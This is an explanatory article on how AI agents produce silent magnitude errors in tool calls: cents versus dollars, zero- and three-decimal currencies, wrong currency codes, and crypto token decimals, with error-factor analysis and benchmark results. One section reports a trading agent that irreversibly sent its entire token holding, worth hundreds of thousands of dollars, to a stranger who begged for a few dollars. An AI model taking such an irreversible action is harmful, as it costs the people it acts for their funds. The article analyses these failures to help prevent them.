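# Misreading units, currency denominations and numeric formats in AI agents' tool calls

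## How a number passes from a request to an action, and where its size can change

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software tools that let it take actions such as sending a payment, booking a flight, setting a timer or deleting old files. Most of these actions have a size, which the agent sets by writing a number. If the tool reads that number in a different unit, currency or format from the one the agent intended, the action will be the wrong size. For example, a customer owed $42 might receive $4,200 or 42 cents.

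People made this kind of mistake before AI agents did. In 1999 the Mars Climate Orbiter flew too low and was lost at Mars because ground software gave thruster impulse in pound-force seconds and the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds, underestimating the impulse by a factor of 4.45. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the ground software did not follow it.

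### The call and its schema

A language model produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives a value for each of its inputs. An ordinary program then carries out the request. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the exchange in five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the tool's code with the values in the call and sends the result back to the model, which then answers the user or makes another call.

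Tool calls usually take the form of JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of $42 and the agent writes:

```json
{"name": "refund", "arguments": {"order": "A-1042", "amount": 4200}}
```

Each named value inside the call is an argument; this call has two, `order` and `amount`. Whether 4200 is right depends on the refund tool's unit, which the call doesn't specify. The customer gets $42.00 if the tool takes amounts in cents, but $4,200 if it takes them in dollars. The example comes from tianpan.co's blog post *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*.

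The agent learns which arguments a tool takes from the tool schema, a machine-readable description that the developer supplies. The schema gives the tool's name, a short description of what it does, and each argument's name, type and any limits on its value. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a common standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools in the same way. For the refund, the amount's entry might be just `"amount": {"type": "number"}`. Software can check a call against the schema before running it, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's calls conform to the schema.

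That comparison cannot tell the two refunds apart. In JSON Schema, the language in which developers usually write these descriptions, the type "number" admits any integer or decimal, including exponential notation such as 2.99792458e8 (*Numeric types*). The text string "42" fails the check, but the numbers 42 and 4200 both pass, and both would still pass if the type were "integer". Developers can also set a minimum, a maximum or a rule that the value be a multiple of something. On a tool that counts dollars, a maximum of 500 would stop the 4200 but let through a $5 refund that the agent had written as 500. The developer can put "in cents" in the argument's description, where the model will read it, but descriptions play no part in validation (JSON Schema, *Annotations*). Vasters (2026), in *JSON Structure*, proposes unit and currency keywords for a related schema language, but these would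 also leave validation unchanged.

So the wrong refund goes through and the tool reports success. This is a silent failure, meaning a call that a tool accepts and reports as successful although it did something other than what the agent meant. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between syntactic failures, which the executing program catches, and semantic ones, which run without an error. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents whose tools change over time, has a category for calls in which the tool and the format are correct but a value is wrong, such as a wrong date. A refund that is a hundred times too large also belongs in that category, but the category doesn't show the size of the error, which is usually the most important thing to know when the value is an amount of money or time.

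### The error factor

One ratio makes a refund in the wrong unit comparable with a timer in the wrong unit. The error factor is

r = executed quantity / intended quantity

with both quantities in the same unit. A value of 1 means no error, 100 a hundredfold excess, 0.01 a hundredth of what the agent intended. The condition about units matters, because different digits can stand for the same quantity. The automatic grader in *FinRetrieval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look up financial figures, accepts "13,359 thousand" as equal to "13.359 million". When two figures really differ, its instructions ask for the size of the gap, for instance a thousandfold difference.

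Because r ranges so widely, its base-10 logarithm is often easier to use. The logarithm is the number of places the decimal point has moved, positive when the amount is too large and negative when it is too small.

| What goes wrong | r | log₁₀ r |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes cents, tool counts dollars | 100 | 2 |
| Agent writes dollars, tool counts cents | 0.01 | −2 |
| Agent writes seconds, tool counts milliseconds | 0.001 | −3 |
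| Agent reads a German "1,500" (one and a half) as fifteen hundred | 1,000 | 3 |
| Agent writes whole coins, tool counts the smallest units of a cryptocurrency with d token decimals | 10⁻ᵈ | −d |
| Agent writes yuan, tool counts dollars, at seven yuan to the dollar | 7 | 0.85 |

A cryptocurrency's ledger stores amounts as whole numbers, and token decimals are the number of decimal places by which it scales them. With six decimals, the ledger records one coin as 1,000,000, so the agent in the table would send a millionth of what it intended.

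Logarithms of the error factors also give more useful averages than the factors themselves. If one refund is a hundred times too large and another is a hundred times too small, the mean of the two factors is about 50, which makes it look as if the agent tends to overpay. The mean of their base-10 logarithms is 0, because the errors are balanced in direction, and the mean of the logarithms' absolute values is 2, which corresponds to an error of a hundred times.

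Faults can also combine, in which case their error factors multiply. Suppose a customer writes "1,500" in German format, meaning €1.50. An agent reads it as fifteen hundred euros, then enters 1500 in a tool that counts cents, so the customer gets €15.00. The combined error factor is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so two separate misunderstandings look like a slip of one digit. Two faults with inverse factors, such as 100 and 0.01, cancel out, and a test that checks only the final amount would miss both.

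The size of an error doesn't measure its harm. A refund with r = 0.01 pays one hundredth of the intended amount, which leads to a complaint and a second payment. If an agent means to delete files older than thirty days and the tool receives a limit a thousand times shorter, the number is again too small, but the tool deletes nearly every file.

### Three points of entry

The agent handles a number up to three times: when it reads the user's text, when it writes the tool call's argument, and when it reads the tool's reply.

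An agent can misread an amount in the user's text before it calls any tool. A German customer who asks for a refund of "1.500 Euro" means 1,500 euros, but an agent that takes the point for a decimal marker reads it as 1.50 euros. The agent can then choose the right tool and convert euros to cents correctly but still refund a thousandth of the amount, and checking the conversion would not reveal the error.

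An agent can also introduce the error while writing the argument, even after it has correctly identified the quantity. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), a paper on training agents to recover from their own errors, records one such case. The user wanted a budget limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan, and the tool took dollars. The agent noticed this and planned to convert the sum first. But it issued both calls in a single step, so it filled in the budget before the converted figure, 2,857.14, had come back, and wrote 20000 instead. The tool accepted this limit, which was seven times the intended amount. In the next step the agent compared the two results, recognised the mistake and corrected the limit. Most errors measured in the same paper were not repaired. When another model reviewed the work of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks, it found that the agent later corrected about 19%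 of the steps in which it had made an error of any kind.

Agents seem to find it easy to copy a number into a tool call unchanged. In the tasks that Noorain and colleagues built, the agent had to choose the next tool by a rule and pass it an integer from one turn earlier. All 389 errors that the models made with no earlier mistake in the context were wrong choices of tool, not miscopied numbers. The integers had no units, so the result isn't direct evidence about cents or milliseconds, but it suggests that errors are more likely when the number has to change before it enters the call.

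According to a post on tianpan.co, a model can pick the wrong convention because its training data contains both. In code for some payment services `amount: 100` means $1, in much other code it means $100, and the model follows whichever the context resembles. This is plausible, but the post offers no measurements to support it. Stating the convention in the tool's description does not always prevent the error. *Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a small model, Qwen3-4B, filling in a field for centuries. The tool's description told it to enter 18 for the 1700s, but for the 17th century it entered 16 instead of 17.

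Finally, the agent can misread what the tool sends back. The sample reply in *Create a refund*, a developer reference page from the payment company Stripe, contains `"amount": 1000`, `"currency": "usd"` and `"status": "succeeded"`. Stripe counts in the currency's smallest unit, so this is a refund of $10.00, but nothing in the reply shows that the amount is in cents. By contrast, the sample weather reply in OpenAI's guide gives a temperature of 25 with the unit C. An agent that reads the refund as $1,000 has not changed the payment, but it may tell the customer the wrong amount or try to take back money that never left the account.

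A misread reply does the most damage in the next call, when the agent acts on the wrong figure. Say a tool returns a balance of 1000, in cents, and the user has asked the agent to move half of it to savings. The agent reads the balance as $1,000, decides to move $500 and correctly enters 50000 in a transfer tool that counts cents. If the account has an overdraft, the transfer may well go through, at a hundred times the intended amount. Anyone who inspects only that call will blame the conversion, which was correct. Diao and colleagues point out that the step where an error surfaces may not be the decision that caused it. They call the later step an inherited consequence if nothing the agent could see at that point exposed the mistake. Finding where a magnitude error entered therefore means going back through the whole record of the task.

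### Representation or judgment

An agent can also move the wrong amount of money because it decided badly. Suppose it concludes that an angry customer deserves $4,200 in compensation for a $42 order, and writes 420000 for a tool that takes amounts in cents. The tool pays the amount the agent intended, so the error factor is 1. This is an error of judgment, and a better grasp of units would not prevent it. In a representation error, the intended quantity is right, but a unit, currency or number format changes it.

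We can tell them apart by checking whether the agent named the right quantity when it stated its intention. In the case from Li and Cai, it clearly did. The agent's reasoning described a dollar budget worth 20,000 yuan, but the argument it wrote meant a different amount. When an agent leaves no reasoning, its message to the user can serve instead. If the message is "I have refunded your $42" and the payment was $4,200, that is good evidence of a representation error.

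The test is harder to apply when the agent has misread its source. An agent that reads "1.500 Euro" as one euro fifty will sincerely state that it intends to refund €1.50, which is the wrong amount. A more useful statement in such cases is one that identifies the amount without giving digits, such as "refund the amount the customer asked for". If the agent meant that, its intention was right and the error came from the number format. The size of the error can also be some evidence of a representation error, since a poor decision will seldom be off by a factor of exactly 100 or 1,000. Representation errors do not always produce such round factors, however, and in the yuan case the factor was 7.

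Some cases are hard to classify. In another example from Diao and colleagues, the user orders "a five pound bag of rice", and the tool has a field for the quantity of each item. Qwen3-4B enters 5. They read this as a confusion of weight with item count. That would make it a representation error, because the model entered pounds in a field that counts bags, and the error factor would have been 5 if a shop had filled the order. But the model may have interpreted the request as five bags. In that case the 5 correctly represented the intended quantity, and the intended quantity was wrong. The call is the same either way, so only a statement such as "one bag, weighing five pounds" would distinguish the two.

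## Payments in cents, in yen and in the wrong currency

When an agent refunds $42, it writes either 42 or 4200, and the tool counts either dollars or cents. That gives four outcomes:

| The agent writes | The tool counts dollars | The tool counts cents |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | pays $42, r = 1 | pays $0.42, r = 0.01 |
| 4200 | pays $4,200, r = 100 | pays $42, r = 1 |

Stripe's *Supported currencies* requires every API request to give its `amount` in the currency's minor unit, the smallest standard subdivision. If an agent calling Stripe directly enters a $42 refund as 42, the customer gets 42 cents. For the agent to overpay by confusing dollars and cents, there must be another layer between it and Stripe, such as a refund tool that takes dollars and multiplies them by 100. An agent that recognises a Stripe refund may convert $42 to cents itself and send 4200. The tool multiplies again, and Stripe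 receives 420000. Each conversion is correct in itself, but together they produce a $4,200 refund unless something caps refunds at the original payment.

Stripe refuses most charges below $0.50 so that its fee doesn't exceed the payment, and this happens to catch some unit mistakes. An agent that means to charge $42 but writes 42 will get an error, because the amount is 42 cents. If the price is $60 and it writes 60, the charge goes through at 60 cents. The minimum catches this mistake only for prices under $50, and Stripe states it for charges, not refunds. The upper limit for most cards is twelve digits, or just under ten billion dollars, which is too high to be a useful check.

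Stripe's *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, an article by engineer Steve Kaliski about the company's toolkit for agents, uses both dollars and cents. In the sample prompts, a user asks for an invoice or a payment link for $100, and the 100 has to become 10000 before it reaches Stripe. In another sample, the code creates a virtual card for a $300 flight and sets the spending limit to "30000". If the limit were set to 300 instead, the card would be capped at $3 and the airline's charge would visibly fail. The opposite mistake, entering 30000 in a tool that takes dollars, would create a card with a $30,000 limit. The flight charge would still go through, so the error would stay hidden until somebody spent more than $300.

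The toolkit also shortens Stripe's replies. After creating a payment link, the agent gets back only an ID and a web address. Kaliski's reason is that a model handles later steps better when it has fewer values to look at. That's sensible, but the shorter reply also leaves out the amount, which the agent could have compared with the request.

### Why "multiply by 100" is not a general rule

The number of minor units in a currency varies. The international standard ISO 4217, ISO's *Codes for the representation of currencies* (2015), assigns each currency a three-letter code such as USD, and gives the decimal relationship between the currency and its minor unit where it has one. If d is the number of decimal places, then

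number to write = sum × 10ᵈ

US dollars and euros have two decimal places. Japanese yen and South Korean won have none, because neither has a minor unit in use, and Kuwaiti and Bahraini dinars have three, because a dinar has 1,000 fils. An agent that always multiplies by 100 to convert to the minor unit therefore makes yen and won amounts 100 times too large and these dinar amounts 10 times too small. It turns a refund of ¥4,200 into ¥420,000, and a refund of 42 dinars into 4.2 dinars.

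Ordinary software makes the same mistake when it reads amounts. CoachRx, whose coaching software takes payments through Stripe, describes how a platform that treats every Stripe amount as cents will show 1,000 yen as 10.00 yen. The company has corrected its own handling of zero-decimal currencies, but its list of them includes the Hungarian forint and the Ugandan shilling, and Stripe requires two extra digits for charges in both.

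A list of exceptions is not enough to get every amount right, because the exceptions are not stable. Stripe lists 16 zero-decimal currencies, including the yen, the won, the Vietnamese dong and the Chilean peso, whose amounts are written without multiplying by 100. The Icelandic króna no longer has a minor unit, but Stripe still requires two zeros at the end to keep older programs working, and 5 krónur is therefore written as 500. The Ugandan shilling follows the same rule but is also on the zero-decimal list, so an agent that checked only the list would charge a hundredth of the intended amount.

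For two other currencies, Hungarian forints and New Taiwan dollars, Stripe accepts charges with two decimals but limits manual payouts, which move money to the business's bank account, to whole forints or dollars. A business with a balance of 10.45 forints can pay out 10 forints by entering 1000, but Stripe rejects the payout if it enters 1045.

Other payment companies have different exceptions. Adyen's *Currency codes* departs from ISO 4217 for four currencies (the Chilean peso, the Cape Verdean escudo, the Indonesian rupiah and the Icelandic króna) and tells developers to follow Adyen's table where the two differ. Some sums come out the same at Adyen and Stripe, while others don't:

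| Intended charge | ISO decimal places | Number for Stripe | Number for Adyen | r if Adyen receives Stripe's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 US dollars | 2 | 4200 | 4200 | 1 |
| 5,000 Japanese yen | 0 | 5000 | 5000 | 1 |
| 5,000 Icelandic krónur | 0 | 500000 | 500000 | 1 |
| 5,000 Chilean pesos | 0 | 5000 | 500000 | 0.01 |
| 5,000 Ugandan shillings | 0 | 500000 | 5000 | 100 |
| 50,000 Indonesian rupiah | 2 | 5000000 | 50000 | 100 |

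An agent that knows ISO 4217 can still send the wrong amount. Knowing which company handles the payment may not be enough either, because Adyen's Terminal API doesn't use minor units, although other Adyen APIs do.

Payment companies also differ in how they read amounts in dinars. Checkout.com divides amounts in Bahraini and Kuwaiti dinars by 1,000 and requires the last digit to be 0, according to its guide *Format the amount value*. That requirement happens to catch an agent that writes 42 for 42 dinars, but not one that writes 4200, which Checkout.com would accept as 4.2 dinars. Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies* specifies two implied decimals for every currency, so multiplying by 100 is correct there, and an agent should write 100 yen as 10000 and 42 dinars as 4200.

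A Stripe user proposed on GitHub that the company's software libraries handle the conversion, so that nobody would have to remember it. The maintainers declined, saying that a list of zero-decimal currencies fixed in the library would be wrong for everyone as soon as Stripe added another. They thought a service that programs could query for the current list would be better, but had no plans to build one soon.

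A model that learned the list from its training data has the same problem as that library, because the list changes. SIX, the Swiss company that maintains the ISO 4217 lists, announces amendments on its page *Your Source for Financial Data Standards*. On 1 January 2026, for example, it moved the Bulgarian lev to the list of historic currencies because Bulgaria had adopted the euro.

### How shopping protocols for agents write a price

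Several companies have published protocols for agents that buy things, and each had to choose how to write amounts. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* introduces one of them, an open standard that Stripe created with OpenAI and Meta. It covers a purchase from cart to completed checkout. A sample merchant reply lists an item with a `total` of 2000 and gives the currency, "usd", once for the whole session. By Stripe's usual rule this is $20.00, but the item doesn't show that the amount is in cents, and neither does Stripe's refund reply.

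The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard from Google, does a similar job. Its general guidelines, Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), give the format of amounts as "Minor units (cents)". The word in brackets helps with dollars and euros but could do harm with yen, because a model that takes "cents" literally will multiply the amount by 100.

In Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* (2026), the record of a refund or other adjustment has an `amount`, again an integer in "minor units (cents)", but no currency field beside it. An agent that sees a refund of 4200 therefore has to find the currency elsewhere in the order before it can tell whether this means $42 or ¥4,200. A later version of the *Schema Reference* (2026) requires an ISO 4217 code alongside the estimated totals of a purchase. The merchant chooses that currency from the context or from the buyer's apparent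 location on the internet. If the merchant uses the location of the agent's server instead of the user's, the price may be in a currency the user didn't expect.

In Adyen's interface for agents' carts, the merchant's reply gives the price of each line item in minor units. Adyen advises merchants to fill in as many fields as they can, because the agent presents the totals directly to the shopper. The agent then has to convert minor units to a price a person can read. If it gets this wrong, the shopper may approve a different price from the one they will pay.

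The alternative is to write the amount as people do, as a string with a decimal point where needed. In *Currency Support*, a guide from another payment company, Onerway, $99.99 is "99.99" and a thousand yen is "1000". According to *Monetary fields*, a design record, one team chose this format, with a currency code next to it, because it is easy to understand, needs little documentation and works better for currencies that have no minor unit. PayPal, Apple Pay and Google Wallet also use it, according to the record.

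Decimal strings seem safer for a language model, since it can usually copy the number from the user's message. But an agent used to minor units can still write "4200" for $42, which is a valid way of writing $4,200. Whole minor units have a small advantage here because a field that accepts only integers will reject 42.50. An agent that forgets to convert therefore gets an error when the price includes cents, but not when it is exactly $42.

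An agent that shops in several places will have to handle several of these formats, sometimes within one purchase. *Under the Hood*, Google's introduction to UCP (Handa and Gupta, 2026), describes UCP as compatible with the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which supports secure payments by agents. One price may therefore pass through a shopping protocol, a payment protocol and a payment company's own interface. Whoever connects them has to check at every step that both sides write the amount the same way.

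A UCP merchant lists a ¥4,200 item as 4200. If the agent copies that figure into Stripe, it pays the right amount. If it copies the figure into Tazapay, which assumes two decimals, it pays ¥42. If it then learns to add two zeros for yen and does the same in Stripe, it pays ¥420,000. A test in dollars would not reveal these errors, because all three use 4200 for $42. A team that tests only in its home currency could easily conclude that copying figures between minor-unit interfaces is safe.

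### The right number in the wrong currency

An agent can also convert to minor units correctly but name the wrong currency. The amount is then off by a factor of the exchange rate, as with the budget of 20,000 yuan that an agent entered as dollars. This mistake is easy to make because currencies share symbols and names. Customers in the United States, Canada and Australia all write "$42", and the ¥ sign can mean yen or yuan. ISO currency codes are unambiguous, but someone still has to decide which one applies.

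When Bulgaria switched to the euro, shops had to display prices in both lev and euros from August 2025 to August 2026, at a fixed rate of 1.95583 lev to the euro, according to SIX. An agent that took the 42 from "42 lev" and paid €42 would have paid almost twice the correct price of €21.47. An error by a factor of 1.96 is harder to spot than one by a factor of 100, because the wrong price is still plausible.

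With yen, two errors can nearly cancel. Suppose an agent refunds a ¥4,200 order and writes 4200, which is correct for yen, but gives the currency as "usd". Stripe would process this as $42.00. At 150 yen to the dollar, the customer should have received $28, so the refund is 1.5 times the correct amount (r = 1.5). The wrong currency code also changes the unit from yen to cents, but a yen is worth roughly a cent, so the result looks reasonable.

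Confusing two currencies of very different value can cause far larger errors than confusing a currency with its minor unit. In February 2026, the South Korean crypto exchange Bithumb mistakenly made a payout in bitcoin instead of won, though the mistake was made by a human, not an agent. At 100 million won to the bitcoin, this confusion makes a payment 100,000,000 times too large.

Models sometimes misread a number because of the currency next to it. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,198 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They replaced names, foods, currencies and other local details but kept every number. They tested 14 models on each version, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Each model answered every question three times and had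 to get all three right to receive credit.

In one problem, a pool measuring 6 by 4 by 5 feet is filled at $.1 per cubic foot. The pool holds 120 cubic feet, so filling it costs $12, and almost all the models got this right. In the Haitian version, the price was "HTG .1", a tenth of a gourde. GPT-4o calculated the volume correctly but restated the price as 1 gourde per cubic foot and answered 120 gourdes. Its arithmetic was correct, but the answer was ten times too high because it had misread the price.

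Karim and colleagues suggest that the models had rarely seen gourdes with decimals, because inflation has made fractions of a gourde useless in daily life. If so, what the models had learned about the currency outweighed the digits they were given. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the rewriting also changed "$.1" into "HTG .1", and a point after a space is easier to mistake for punctuation. Writing the price as "0.1 HTG" would have helped to separate the two explanations.

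The pool is also an atypically clear case. Of 18,887 errors across all models and versions, including the original questions, 746 (4%) concerned units or currencies, while 55% were errors of mathematical reasoning and 35% were slips in calculation. Another language model classified the errors, and people checked 50 of its classifications. With 14 models, there were about 117,000 combinations of model, version and question, so unit and currency errors affected fewer than 1% of them. Even if all 746 fell in the third of the questions that contain a currency sign, the rate for those questions would be about 2%. GPT-4o did only slightly worse on the Haitian set as a whole than on the original. It failed 30 questions that it had solved in the original and solved 22 that it had failed, a difference that could well be due to chance.

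These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. But a 1% error rate would still matter in payments, particularly if some amounts were wrong by a factor of ten. A shop that processes ten thousand refunds a month would get a hundred of them wrong.

Converting between currencies is harder for models than reading a price. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for the 2021 GDP per capita of 148 countries in each of 112 currencies. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Aya families and had 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). When the question didn't specify a currency, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17% of the time.

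The scoring works as follows. If r is the model's figure divided by the true one, then

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|r − 1|, 1))

A perfect set of answers scores 100. An answer that is half the true figure earns 50 points, and one that is two or a hundred times the true figure earns none. A low score therefore shows that answers were badly wrong, but not whether they were off by a factor of two or a thousand.

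The models with 70 billion parameters or more scored 75 on average in dollars and about 21 in the other currencies, a drop of 72%. The smaller models fell from 53 to about 12. The gap remained when the questions were in the local language. In Korean, for example, Llama 3.3 scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars.

In these tests the models had to give the figure without working it out first. Bui and colleagues then let them reason, either by splitting the task into separate questions (the figure in dollars, the exchange rate, the multiplication) or by asking for a short explanation before the answer. Both methods brought the large models back to within one per cent of their dollar scores. The small models improved but stayed 31% to 44% below theirs. Both methods also made the answers longer, and for the large models, explaining first raised the cost of a currency question by about 300%.

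An agent usually has an easier task than this, because it is given the amount and can look up the exchange rate with a tool. But when it writes the converted amount straight into a tool call, it is in much the same position as the models that had to answer without showing their working. The results suggest that an agent should convert the currency in a separate step before it fills in the argument. An agent that runs on a small model should also leave the multiplication to a program.

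## A crypto agent that sent 52 million tokens

Cryptocurrencies pose the same problem as dollars and cents, but with many more zeros. Each runs on a shared ledger, called a blockchain, and has its own smallest unit. One ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, is 10¹⁸ wei, and one SOL, the currency of Solana, is 10⁹ lamports. These blockchains also carry thousands of other coins, called tokens, and whoever creates a token chooses how many decimal places it has, known as its token decimals. USDC, a token worth one US dollar that some agents pay with, usually has six.

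The conversion works as it does for minor units, with the token decimals as the power of ten. A payment of 0.42 coins looks like this:

| Coin | Token decimals | 0.42 coins on the ledger | r if the agent assumes 18 decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether | 18 | 420,000,000,000,000,000 | 1 |
| SOL | 9 | 420,000,000 | 10⁹ |
| USDC | usually 6 | 420,000 | 10¹² |

An agent that scales a USDC amount by ether's 18 decimals instead of USDC's six tries to send a trillion times too much. That transfer will fail because no wallet holds so much. The opposite mistake goes through. An agent that scales 0.42 ether by six decimals sends 420,000 wei, a trillionth of the intended payment. The wallet's balance therefore limits how much an agent can overpay, but nothing limits how much it can underpay. The balance usually doesn't limit approvals, which allow another program to withdraw tokens from the wallet later,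 because most Ethereum tokens accept approvals for more than the wallet holds.

You can't always infer a token's decimals from its name. On BNB Smart Chain, a blockchain that works like Ethereum, the common version of USDC has 18 decimals.

### The transfer of 22 February 2026

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent that traded cryptocurrency and posted about it on X. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it with the agent framework OpenClaw and gave it a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, its task was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a memecoin, a token based on a joke, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They gave the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

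On 22 February a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent responded by sending 52,439,283 LOBSTAR (Chloe, 2026, *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*). This was all the LOBSTAR it had, as COIN360 also reports. The agent then posted that it had tried to send a beggar four dollars and accidentally sent everything.

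Estimates of the loss vary. The agent's post valued the tokens at $250,000, SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. The recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for only around $40,000, because there were too few buyers for such a large sale. The price later recovered, and at one point the same tokens would have been worth almost $550,000.

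The intended amount is also uncertain. If the agent meant to send 4 SOL's worth, it sent between about 800 and 1,400 times the intended amount, based on these valuations. If it meant four dollars, it sent at least 60,000 times the intended amount, and had already confused SOL with dollars before it sent anything. Its earlier gifts were worth hundreds of dollars, though, so "four dollars" was probably loose wording.

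### Misread decimals or a forgotten balance

An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but had misread a "raw" reply from the software it used. That would make r = 1,000. The explanation spread quickly, probably because the intended and actual amounts differ only in the position of the decimal point.

Cyberscope, a company that audits crypto projects, lists LOBSTAR with six decimals. In raw form, the wallet's balance would have been about 52,439,283,000,000, so an agent that ignored the decimals would have been wrong by a factor of a million. To be wrong by a factor of a thousand, it would have had to divide by 10⁹, as for SOL, instead of 10⁶, which is a natural mistake for an agent whose main currency is SOL.

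If the agent did make this mistake, it would have seen a balance of 52,439 tokens, worth between $250 and $450 at the reported valuations, and could easily have taken this for the LOBSTAR it had just bought. If it then scaled the amount back up by 10⁹, the second mistake would have cancelled the first, and the transfer would have emptied the wallet. This would explain the amount sent and why the agent noticed nothing odd. But nobody has published the balance reply or the transfer call, and the figure of 52,439 seems to come from dividing the amount sent by 1,000, not from any record of what the agent intended.

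In a simpler version, the agent calculated from the price that 4 SOL would buy 52,439 tokens, then sent a thousand times as many. For that to be true, the inflated number would have had to match the wallet's balance by a remarkable coincidence.

Pash gave a different explanation under the name pashpashpash, in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Hours before the transfer, the agent's session had crashed because a tool name in its history exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider rejected every further request, so Pash had to start a new session. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to disk before it condenses a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. The agent still had its personality files and recovered its habits from old transcripts, but not the fact that its wallet already held 5% of all LOBSTAR. It bought about $300 worth, checked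 the balance, saw 52 million tokens, assumed that it had just bought them all and sent them.

This explains why the agent sent its whole balance, even if it read the decimals correctly. It doesn't explain why the agent believed that $300 had bought 52 million tokens. At the reported valuations, $300 would have bought between 35,000 and 63,000. The agent may not have compared the two figures, but misread decimals would better explain its belief. Pash also writes that the agent's knowledge of the allocation existed only in the crashed conversation, yet he describes the new session reading the transcripts, so the agent may well have had access to that information and missed it.

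Pash's explanation is more likely, because he could inspect the agent's files and his explanation doesn't depend on an unproven decimal error. If he is right, the agent meant to send the tokens it had just bought and read its balance in the correct unit, but was wrong about where the tokens had come from, so this was not a representation error. Both explanations could be true, since an agent that had forgotten the allocation would also have been less likely to notice a misplaced decimal point. In either case, it could have found the right amount by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance afterwards.

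*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gives a third explanation, that the agent misunderstood a request for a small donation. An AI wrote the entry's text, and the agent's own post contradicts it, since the agent knew that the man wanted a small sum.

Some people suspected a publicity stunt. The transfer brought attention, and trading in LOBSTAR generated fees for the agent's wallet, which held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. HODL FM found no public confirmation of a stunt, but outsiders can't rule one out without the agent's logs.

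### What models do with requests from Ethereum's records

A single incident doesn't show how often agents get token decimals wrong. The largest relevant test is *INTENT2TX* (2026), by Pan, Li and colleagues. They collected Ethereum transactions from 300 days between March 2025 and January 2026 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a plausible user request for each. This gave them 29,921 requests that need one transaction and 1,575 that need several. The model under test reads the request and writes the transaction, choosing which contract (a program on the blockchain) to call, which of its functions to use, and what values to pass.

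One request, for example, is to transfer 4.399312393802940721 LPT, a token with 18 decimals. The correct value is 4399312393802940721. This conversion is unusually easy because the request gives all 18 decimal places, so the model only has to delete the point. If the user had asked for 4.4 LPT, as most people would, the model would have had to write 44 followed by 17 zeros, and models have trouble with long strings of digits.

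Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on a sample of the requests, once with only an address book of common contracts and once with three similar transactions as examples. They also ran the single-transaction answers on a forked chain, a private copy of Ethereum as it stood one block before the original transaction. An answer had the right effect if its changes to the accounts matched the original's to within 1%. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the 16 models.

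| | Without examples | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the strict comparison, one transaction | 0–6% | 19–42% |
| Passed the strict comparison, several transactions | 0–11% | 10–32% |
| Ran on the forked chain | 20–68% | 51–74% |
| Ran and had the right effect | 19–62% | 49–71% |

The strict comparison makes the models look much worse than they were. It requires every value to equal the original, including values that no model could work out from the request. In one swap (an exchange of one coin for another), the user asks for "at least 153.71M units" of a token, but the reference answer gives that amount as a specific 28-digit number and includes a deadline the user never mentioned. GPT-5.2 passed the strict comparison on 6% of single transactions without examples, but 54% of its answers had the right effect when run.

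Pan and colleagues don't count errors in amounts separately, but the difference between the last two rows gives a rough estimate, because it measures silent failures, where a transaction runs but has the wrong effect. For individual models, this difference was between 1 and 8 percentage points without examples and between 1 and 5 points with them. It includes wrong recipients and wrong tokens, so amount errors must account for only part of it. But it excludes amounts so large that the transaction failed, as well as errors that happened to make no difference, such as a minimum price set far too low in a swap that got a good price anyway.

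The three examples helped every model, and they probably also helped with decimals, since a past transfer of the same token shows how many zeros to write. But the benefit may be smaller in practice. Pan and colleagues chose the examples mainly by matching contracts and functions, which users usually don't name in their requests. If they took the contracts and functions from the reference answer, the examples revealed part of the solution.

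They also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by training it further on requests paired with the correct transactions. The training sets ranged from 200 to 28,776 requests, and the model was tested on 1,145 others. More training data generally improved its choice of contract and function and the values it filled in, and the share of fully correct answers was still rising with the largest set. The share of answers in valid JSON fell slightly.

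The gains did not carry over reliably to new kinds of transaction. When Pan and colleagues trained the model only on common types such as transfers, swaps and loans, it improved on some rarer types but stayed weak or got worse on others, including votes on how a project is run. They didn't test whether it could handle tokens with unfamiliar decimals. Training alone probably wouldn't be enough, because each token's creator chooses its decimals and the agent can't infer them from the request, so it has to look them up.

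### A tenfold error in the benchmark itself

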